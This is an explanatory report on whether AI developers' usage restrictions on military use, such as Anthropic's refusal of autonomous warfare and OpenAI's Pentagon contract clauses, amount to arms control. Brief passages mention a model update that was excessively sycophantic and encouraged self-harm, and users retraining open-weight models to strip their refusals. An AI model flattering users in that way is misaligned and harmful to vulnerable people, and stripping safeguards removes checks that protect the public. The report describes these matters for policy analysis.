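# AI companies' limits on military use as a form of arms control

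## Background: AI models, military customers and the rules that bind them

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence forbid their customers to use it for certain military purposes, such as running a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets. These prohibitions appear in a usage policy, which is the set of rules a developer places on what customers may do with its model. The developer may publish these rules or write them into a contract. A single prohibition in a usage policy is a usage restriction. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on any binding rule.

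Arms control is restraint on the development, possession or use of weapons, meant to make war less likely, less harmful or less costly. It is an open question whether a company's terms can provide such restraint for AI where states have not yet agreed to it. Chatham House (2026), in *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance*, argued that the most consequential decisions about AI, including whether it may kill without human oversight, are now made in contract negotiations, while legislatures and international forums produce principles that bind nobody. It contrasted this with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, where imperfect but binding treaties exist.

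In early 2026, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in a separate case in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), but in November Morse still thought the full appeals court was likely to rehear that case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

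### General-purpose models, hosted and open-weight

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads licence plates. Large language models are general-purpose because training on vast amounts of text leaves them able to summarise a report, write computer code, translate a letter or answer a question about chemistry. Examples include Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, also says that others can build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This matters a good deal for military customers, since much of what they use is another company's software with a model inside. A model with access to tools can also carry out a string of tasks without a person directing each step, and developers then call it an agent.

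Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so control over it depends largely on who holds the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a range of arrangements, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models that anyone may download and alter.

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests over a network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that this lets the developer check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its usage policy. The developer can also withdraw a model. In 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm.

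An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Users can switch off its filters or retrain it to remove its built-in refusals, and the developer generally won't know and can't recall the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from a single site. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but copies already downloaded keep working.

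A developer can still attach a usage policy to an open-weight model through its licence. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military applications, but military users allegedly used its models anyway. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern open-weight models, concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once the weights are public.

Another arrangement, which defence ministries have made common, fits neither description well. The developer keeps the weights from the public but supplies the model for use inside the customer's secured systems. Anthropic's Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, works this way. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks a deployed model, and cannot alter the model or shut it down. The model stays as it was on delivery until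 a new one replaces it. Claude Gov is legally a closed product under contract, but Anthropic has given up much of what hosting would have allowed it to see and do.

### From the developer to the ministry

A model usually passes through other companies before a soldier or an analyst uses it. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced one such arrangement to serve US intelligence and defence agencies. Anthropic supplied the Claude models, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, built them into its AI Platform, the software that officials would use. Amazon Web Services provided the cloud computing, in an environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6, which allows classified work. Other defence contractors also act as intermediaries when the products they sell to the government contain Claude or were made with its help.

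Palantir and other platform partners agree to Anthropic's usage policy when they take the model, and their government customers receive the model subject to it. An intelligence officer who uses Palantir's software may never have dealt with Anthropic. The Pentagon's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other things that the commercial policy restricted, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court called this "a purely contractual limit".

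The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which President Trump has rebranded the Department of War) also offers a more direct route to commercial models. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to them. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini came first and that ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026. Officials had planned to include Claude too, until the dispute. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the portal reached that level of use in September 2026.

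A developer and a defence ministry can negotiate terms directly. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier.

### Four military uses

Such models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In their announcement, Anthropic and Palantir mentioned not only the intelligence agencies but also an American insurer that had used the same combination of Claude and Palantir's platform, with 78 AI agents, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Inspecting the software would not reveal which customer had bought it. A restriction on a dual-use product therefore has to specify a use, and military uses vary widely.

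**Office work** is the most plainly civilian use. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is for unclassified, document-heavy tasks. OpenAI's examples include summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and generating compliance checklists. A contracting officer who asks it to shorten a forty-page regulation is doing what any office worker might do.

**Intelligence analysis** means working out what is happening from more material than people can review. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, is the standard example. Its early algorithms, some of them Google's, marked objects in drone video so that analysts did not have to watch all of it. According to Lawfare, a US publication on national-security law, Google's algorithms supported the project's work in Afghanistan until the company's contract ended in 2019.

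**Targeting support** helps people decide what to attack, in what order and with what. Maven grew into this role, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, is a Palantir product that combines satellite images, other sensor data and troop positions. Defense One (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, described the process it serves. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools, and a specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to the available munitions. Software can speed up each step. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before the system existed.

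Sources disagree about how much of this a language model does. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven and Claude as a combined system that commanders can use to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One reports that Claude does not recommend targets directly, but connects other modules and models and makes them easier for an operator to use. The two descriptions may be compatible, since an interface through which a commander requests a ranked list contributes to the list. But they lead to different answers about whether Claude "selects targets", and a usage restriction may depend on those exact words.

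An **autonomous weapon**, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a crew might send a drone to destroy radar vehicles in an area, and the drone would find, choose and attack one without anyone approving that particular vehicle. The draft text under negotiation in Geneva, which Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) quote in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, similarly describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

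### Why the first three are hard to define as weapons

The drone carries out the attack itself, whereas office work, intelligence analysis and targeting support produce a document, a marked image or a list, which can cause harm only if a person later acts on it. A definition of weapons that ignored this difference would include maps and telephones.

Targeting support can come close to being an autonomous weapon. Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes that parts of the company's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system completes the link from sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Only this approval, and how much thought goes into it, distinguishes the arrangement from an autonomous weapon. *Testing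 the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports from the war in Gaza that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

One piece of software also does several of these jobs. The US Army teaches Maven as a command-and-control system, and *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) mentions weather and troop locations among the data it handles. A ban on Maven as a weapon would also ban its use for tracking weather and troops. Maven started by sorting video and later acquired target lists, and it would be hard to say which update made it a weapon.

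People who know Maven well disagree about whether it is a weapons system. A four-star US general called it "absolutely a weapons system", according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that the outlet Hvylya relayed. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, agreed and argued that Maven's users should train as they would for a weapon. Other targeting experts rejected the term, though they conceded to Manson that the military had unofficially used Maven for targeting.

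Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it (the United States has not) to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, so software that falls outside that category may escape review. Companies' usage restrictions can leave a similar gap. Shoker and Dorsey complain that the companies' "red lines" concentrate on fully autonomous weapons and so set a remarkably low bar, while the companies help to build the targeting tools that armies use today. The complaint seems fair with respect to coverage, because a ban on autonomous weapons does not apply to a system in which a person still gives the final approval, however hurried.

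### International humanitarian law

All four uses are subject to law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is the set of treaty and customary rules on how parties to a conflict may fight. It applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they learn that it would break the other rules.

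Suppose a targeting system lists a vehicle depot that is next door to a clinic. Distinction requires the attacker to check whether the army still uses the depot. Proportionality requires weighing the likely harm to people in the clinic against what destroying the depot would achieve. Precautions might mean looking at a newer satellite image, using a smaller bomb, or waiting until night, when the clinic is empty. Software could help with each of these, and defenders of AI targeting say it does. Shoker and Dorsey reply that public evidence of fewer civilian casualties is poor, and that a pace of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, as in Iran, may overwhelm anyone's ability to verify them. They add that a technically advanced military may face a stricter standard, because its tools make more precautions feasible.

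These duties fall on states and on the people who fight for them. A company's usage policy binds by contract and can forbid things that the law of war allows, whereas an "all lawful uses" clause permits anything legal. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so a government with the clause may put a model into one if its own lawyers conclude that the weapon can comply with the rules above. Dorsey and colleagues identify the difficulty as one of interpretation, since states still disagree about definitions and the clause leaves the customer to decide what the law permits. Mass surveillance of a country's own population in peacetime is limited by domestic and human rights law, not humanitarian law. Of the two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop, therefore, only the one on autonomous warfare is a candidate for arms control.

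## What the companies' military restrictions say

A soldier who opens an ordinary account with an AI company has to follow its public usage policy, like any other customer. A defense ministry that signs a contract with the company usually negotiates its own terms, and outsiders rarely see more than extracts. The public rules and the negotiated terms have been diverging. In 2026, Anthropic tightened its public rules on weapons, while its main competitors agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for almost anything legal.

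### The public usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, has a section on weapons that bars customers from designing, producing or testing them, mounting them on drones or other vehicles, or writing or running software to operate them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Another section bars tracking people without their consent, and its examples include "battlefield management" alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. The placement is odd because battlefield management systems track fuel, ammunition and friendly units as well as people, and it isn't clear whether the restriction covers those uses.

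Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by The Verge, describes a wider weapons ban and says Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. An earlier version of the policy, reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, prohibited designing weapons and "weaponization and delivery processes" but did not mention targeting or fire control. Under that text, someone who had used Claude to write aiming software could have argued that software is not a weapon. The new policy rules out that argument, so this change seems to be somewhat more than a clarification.

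The 2026 policy also has rules for unarmed machines. If Claude steers a drone or vehicle where people may be present and no human approves its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. An army could hardly accept this condition for a scouting drone that an enemy is trying to jam. But Anthropic may change any of these rules in contracts with "certain governmental customers" if it judges that the contract's restrictions and its own safeguards are adequate.

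OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, cover weapons more briefly and rely more on permission. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use" and any work for national security, intelligence or law enforcement that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. The October 2025 version already had this approval rule, but it did not cover law enforcement. OpenAI can grant a particular partner an exception to a prohibition, case by case. The criteria are in OpenAI's principles for national-security partnerships, published separately in July 2026.

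Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention weapons. It has general bans on facilitating violence and on tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It also requires human supervision of automated decisions that seriously affect individual rights in high-risk domains, but its examples are areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Google allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms, and a defence ministry would presumably argue that most of its work qualifies.

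*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. It counted only restrictions that developers named explicitly and found 127 distinct ones. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI 46, Meta 44 and the French developer Mistral 38. Only seven developers explicitly restricted weapons: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Stability AI and the research institute AI2. By comparison, 26 restricted misinformation.

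The count probably makes the industry look more restrictive than it is, because Klyman sampled only developers that had a usage policy, and dozens had none. But a policy without a weapons clause may still restrict weapons indirectly, for instance through a ban on illegal content, which all 30 policies included. The policies differed so much that a distributor would struggle to apply them all. Amazon Web Services, which hosts Claude for classified work, also sold models from six other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of theirs on fewer than 60% of the restrictions.

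The entries for Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI in the table below describe their terms in 2024, which may have changed since.

| Company and text | What it bars | Who must comply | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy, November 2026 | Designing, making or testing weapons; arming drones; targeting and fire-control software; tracking people without consent | All customers, and end users of products that contain Claude | Government contracts whose restrictions and safeguards Anthropic judges adequate |
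| OpenAI, usage policies, November 2026 | Developing, procuring or using weapons; unapproved national-security work; automating high-stakes actions without human review | All users | Case-by-case approval of a specific partner and use |
| Google, generative AI policy, December 2024 | Facilitating violence; tracking people without consent (no weapons clause) | Users of Google products that refer to the policy | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes; substantial public benefit |
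| Meta, Llama licence, 2024 | Weapons; military applications | Everyone who takes the licence | US defence and national-security users, from November 2024 |
| Mistral, terms of use, April 2024 | Weapons | Customers of its hosted service | The downloadable Mixtral-8x7B came without a usage policy |
| Microsoft, Phi-2 licence, April 2024 | No usage restrictions | – | – |
| xAI, Grok-1 licence, April 2024 | No usage restrictions | – | – |

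Mistral's weapons ban applied to customers who sent requests to its servers, but anyone could download Mixtral and use it for weapons without breaking a rule. In an earlier post on the same survey, Klyman pointed out that a weapons manufacturer may also privately negotiate a permissive contract, so regulators and the public believe in a ban that no longer binds the customers who matter most.

### How the bans loosened

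The best-known promise was in Google's 2018 AI principles. A section headed "Applications we will not pursue" covered surveillance and any technology meant mainly to injure people or to directly help others do so. This pledge was stronger than a usage policy in one respect. It was about what Google itself would do, so Google could keep it without monitoring its customers.

OpenAI was the first of the large developers to relax its restrictions on military use. Shoker recalls in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the company completely prohibited military use when she joined in 2021. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the line on "military and warfare". Its changelog for 10 January does not mention the deletion and records only that the company had made the policies clearer and more specific to each service. OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that its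 tools still could not be used to harm people or develop weapons, but that some "national security use cases" fitted its mission. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools.

In November 2024 Meta opened Llama, its family of open-weight models, to US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. The licence still prohibited military applications for everyone else. Meta's restriction therefore depended on which country's military would use the models, which makes it look more like an export control than a judgement about weapons.

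In February 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to pursue four applications of AI, including those that contravened principles of international law and human rights, according to AllSides' *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. The Chinese portal 新浪网, citing Japan's Kyodo news agency, reported in *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026) that the deal covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The detailed terms were not public, so it is unclear whether those exclusions are outright or conditional. On 1 May the Department of War named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner, a researcher who fought the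 deal from inside, reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed".

Anthropic loosened its terms for one class of customer but never deleted a general ban of this kind, and it kept the two prohibitions that later led to its dispute with the Pentagon. AI Spectrum India lists intelligence, cyber work, operational planning, modelling and simulation among the uses Anthropic still allows. Anthropic also supports partially autonomous weapons. It objects to fully autonomous ones partly on the grounds that the technology is not yet reliable enough, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026. Shoker pointed out that a restriction based on reliability may disappear when the models improve.

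### What an "all lawful uses" clause permits

How much the phrase limits military use depends on what the law forbids, and US law places very few limits on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national-security law, found many statutes on the use of armed force but none specifically on autonomous weapons. The main rule is an internal Pentagon policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. That revision was still the latest when Shoker wrote in February 2026.

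The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. A person need not approve each attack. A commander may exercise enough judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against which targets.

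Astral Codex Ten objects that the institution that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive whenever it likes, so a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has agreed to whatever later versions allow. Shoker views the directive more favourably. She thinks Anthropic was asking for roughly what it already required, and wonders why the Pentagon fought over the request. One of her explanations is that the two sides disagreed about what human judgement means in practice. If so, the clause would have settled the disagreement in the Pentagon's favour.

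More laws cover surveillance, but they leave a large gap for data that the government buys. An agency generally needs a court's permission to wiretap an American. But if it buys information about the same person from a technology firm or a data broker, it can mostly analyse that information as it pleases, according to Astral Codex Ten. The main enforceable exception is certain mobile-phone location data, because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision.

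Until recently, the main protection against mass surveillance was that no agency had enough staff to read a month of messages from millions of people. Searching for a dissident's name would miss every message that did not contain it. A language model can read all the messages and take context into account. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen. According to the post, the government could compute this score from purchased data without breaking existing law.

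### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and making high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language that OpenAI published and relies on to enforce these limits is much weaker than the list.

The first clause lets the Department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI did not identify the protocols.

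Under the next clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". That condition makes the clause weaker than the red line, because it forbids only what some other rule already forbids. Since Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate judgement rather than human control of each attack, it is hard to name a case where the clause would apply. Other high-stakes decisions are also off limits only if the same authorities require a human to approve them.

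A further sentence cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This requirement governs how the Department fields such weapons, which presupposes that it may field them.

The intelligence clauses are structured like the weapons clause. Under them, any handling of private information will comply with the surveillance statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. They prohibit "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". They also prohibit use for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of the army as police) and other law.

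On a plain reading, then, none of the February clauses forbids anything that law or policy would otherwise allow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to saying so in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), where he wrote that the Department "reflects" the company's principles "in law and policy". Restating the law in a contract adds no further limit, but it has some value because a violation then gives OpenAI a ground to terminate.

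After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI and the Department added two sentences on 2 March. The first bars using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, although it too begins with a reference to applicable laws. The second records the Department's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is the only part of the published text that appears to go beyond the law. The amended contract would prohibit the loyalty score built from purchased data, which the law would mostly allow.

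The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a possible loophole. Astral Codex Ten describes how agencies may keep Americans' communications that they collect "incidentally" while looking for foreigners, and then search them for a particular person. The two parties might disagree about whether such a search counts as deliberate surveillance under the contract. OpenAI also reported that the Department had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the services without a new agreement, but this assurance is not in the two sentences OpenAI published.

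OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in policy would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, but the clause about human control refers to Department policy without a date. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed, and the post calls OpenAI's interpretation highly non-standard.

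The company also points out that its models run only in the cloud, and it believes that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre could steer a drone from a distance, as human pilots do.

The companies' contracts may contain stronger terms that the public can't see. In March The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only "snippets". A lawsuit later led to the release of more than 400 pages of Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found that the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI had no such section, though the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks. The original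 contracts, from July 2025, were worth up to $200 million each, and all four companies had agreed to language about refining their models for areas including "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set.

A model trained to refuse some requests can restrict a user even where the contract does not. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one of the documents had a clause in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whether or not the signed contract included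 this clause, it shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused.

### A lawful request that Anthropic's wording forbids

Suppose a US defence contractor asks for help with the software of a radar-hunting drone like the one in the earlier example. The crew sets only an area, a time limit and a type of target. Civilians stay away from the area, the weapon has passed the Department's tests, and the Department's lawyers and senior officials have approved it. The radar vehicles are military objectives, and the crew's choices can count as appropriate human judgement under Directive 3000.09. The request is lawful, so a supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause would have no contractual grounds to object.

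Anthropic's public policy bars a contractor from using its models to develop targeting and engagement software. The ban applies to every customer, even where the law permits such work. It would still apply if a soldier had to approve each shot, because the policy lists fire-control software as prohibited whether or not a person makes the decision to fire.

The Pentagon's terms with Anthropic were narrower than the company's public weapons ban. They barred lethal autonomous warfare, which presumably covers the first drone, but the version that needs a soldier's approval looks like the partially autonomous weapons that Anthropic supports. A large part of the public ban therefore did not apply to the customer most likely to want weapons.

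Whether OpenAI's restrictions allow the radar-hunting drone depends on the text. The red line in its February announcement rules the drone out, since the model may not direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause seems to allow it, because no policy requires human control of each attack. The July principles are closer to the contract than to the red line. They oppose systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". Under them, however, humans need not decide on every action if they make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration and the area, as the drone's crew did. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) nevertheless calls the February restrictions consistent with the principles. That is true only if "autonomous weapons" in February meant something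 narrower than weapons that pick their own targets.

### The charge that the policies are vague by design

Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on the company's military usage policies before she left in June 2025. She argues that the leading companies have no coherent policy on military use, and that they keep their public wording vague and change it often to preserve "optionality" for the people in charge.

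Shoker's main example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that the trial used OpenAI's open-weight models, and a spokesperson replied that any use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. The model's job was apparently to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. This could count as transcription if the model is judged alone, or as helping build a weapon if it is judged as part of a system that lets a commander tell armed drones what to do. Shoker's complaint is that the policy supports both readings, so the public learned nothing from the spokesperson's assurance.

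She also distrusted the word "direct" in OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons, and expected the company to look for a role for its models in such systems. The July principles partly support her suspicion. They state that targeting is "not categorically disallowed" and do not exclude offensive operations.

The companies have not answered Shoker point by point, but their public statements contain a defence. OpenAI says the July principles are meant to make clear what its technology can and can't do for governments, and the document is franker than anything it had published before. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June, OpenAI (2026) said that its policies had "long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as national security without appropriate human review, and that they ban help with war crimes. Anthropic revises its policy every year and says the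 new examples show how existing rules apply to new capabilities. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

Klyman gives a reasonable argument for general wording. Broad prohibitions can cover harms that nobody thought to list, while a customer with good lawyers can work around a precise one. This argument supports broad prohibitions better than it supports flexible exceptions. Shoker's criticism applies to Anthropic's exception for government customers, which depends entirely on the company's judgement, but not really to its current weapons clause, which is both broad and specific.

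It also still fits OpenAI's principles, which depend almost entirely on the word "appropriate", as Directive 3000.09 does. OpenAI expects the meaning to become clearer as it decides individual cases, and compares the result to "case law". Unlike courts, which publish their decisions, OpenAI has committed only to sharing its precedents "with the company".

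## When a supplier's refusal counts as arms control

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, provides the most widely used definition of arms control. It defines arms control as military cooperation to avoid a war that neither side intends, to reduce the cost and risk of competing in arms, and to limit the violence if war comes anyway. Schelling and Halperin were writing about two nuclear powers that expected to remain enemies. They argued that the military relation between them "is not one of pure conflict and opposition" because both sides share these aims (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

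Schelling and Halperin had states in mind, and some later definitions explicitly limit arms control to states. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it as "agreements that states make" about developing, building, fielding or using weapons. Under that definition, a company cannot practise arms control. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, accepts that a state may act alone and that cooperation may be implicit, but he still expects a state to take the steps. An encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", though it accepts that one side may move first if the goal is to restrain both.

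Who signs an agreement may not settle whether a limit counts as arms control. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status has had little to do with its success. Armies used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success. The United States and the Soviet Union held back on neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without a formal agreement. If an unwritten understanding can count because of its effects, a company's refusal with similar effects might count as arms control "in effect".

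### Disarmament, export controls, ethics and product limits

Disarmament aims to reduce or eliminate weapons. According to *Arms Control and Disarmament*, academic specialists began to prefer the term "arms control" in the early 1950s because they found "disarmament" imprecise and utopian. Arms control can leave arsenals as they are. Larsen points out that it could even lead states to add some kinds of weapons if these made a crisis less likely to turn into war. None of the AI companies' limits amounts to disarmament. Anthropic, for example, was willing to help the Pentagon with intelligence and cyber operations but objected to one kind of warfare.

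An export control is a state's rule about what may leave its territory. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports a control, effective 29 December, on items that armies can use for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. It doesn't stop China's own army from using them, whereas Anthropic's limits applied to its own government. Export controls can still form part of arms control when several supplier states coordinate them. *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls this a "supplier-cartel regime" and gives the missile regime as the purest example. AI companies that all refused the same use would look a bit like such a cartel, but the missile regime's members are governments with police and customs officers.

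Corporate ethics is about what a company is willing to be responsible for. A pacifist printer who turns down an army contract acts on principle even if the army easily finds another printer. But the refusal is not arms control, because the war goes on as before. Google's 2018 pledge not to build weapons was mainly a matter of corporate ethics.

Most usage restrictions are more mundane. Chatham House notes that suppliers often restrict a technology to certain countries or industries, or keep it from children. A developer that forbids autonomous weapons because its model makes too many mistakes is partly issuing a product warning. The warning may prevent accidents, including ones that could start wars, but it no longer applies once the product improves.

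### The five premises

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, describes the leading AI companies as building their own "internal arms control infrastructure". He points to an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives. In his view such staff do the work of treaty inspectors, except that they answer to a chief executive. Extending the claim to military customers, so that usage policies are arms control in effect, requires five premises:

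1. The use that the policy forbids matters militarily.
2. The military cannot readily get an equivalent elsewhere.
3. The limit holds in practice, including inside classified systems.
4. The limit survives pressure from the government and the market.
5. The limit restrains rivals too, or at least does not merely weaken one side.

Later sections cover whether developers can enforce their limits and whether those limits survive a government's retaliation. The other three premises can be tested here.

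Lamberth and Scharre give three reasons why military AI is hard to control, and each is a problem for the claim that a supplier's refusal counts as arms control. AI is a general-purpose technology that many organisations can supply, so a military that one company refuses can go to another supplier. It is also new, and militaries that expect it to change warfare are reluctant to give up options before they know how useful those options are. Finally, outsiders can't easily tell what software a weapon is running, so a rival has little reason to trust that anyone is holding back.

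### A treaty, a pledge and a suspension

The 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently easily meets Schelling and Halperin's definition. As Lamberth and Scharre explain, the ban sets no limit on a laser's power and depends on the weapon's intended purpose, much as a usage restriction on a dual-use model does. It has held so far, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a use without restricting the technology.

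But a usage policy binds only the seller, so a government can look for another supplier. A government that has joined the laser ban can't get round it that way, and the other members have made the same promise. Some treaties are weaker because major powers stay out. By 2007, 155 states had joined the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China had not. Even so, *Arms Control and Arms Race* credits the convention with removing hundreds of thousands of mines.

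In October 2022 six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics of the United States and Unitree of China, signed an open letter, ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' intended applications "when possible". They worried about "untrustworthy people" with makeshift weapons and about losing the public's trust. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence. The letter was mostly about crime and reputation. A strict reader could doubt that it covered armies, although the promise not to arm robots made no exception for them.

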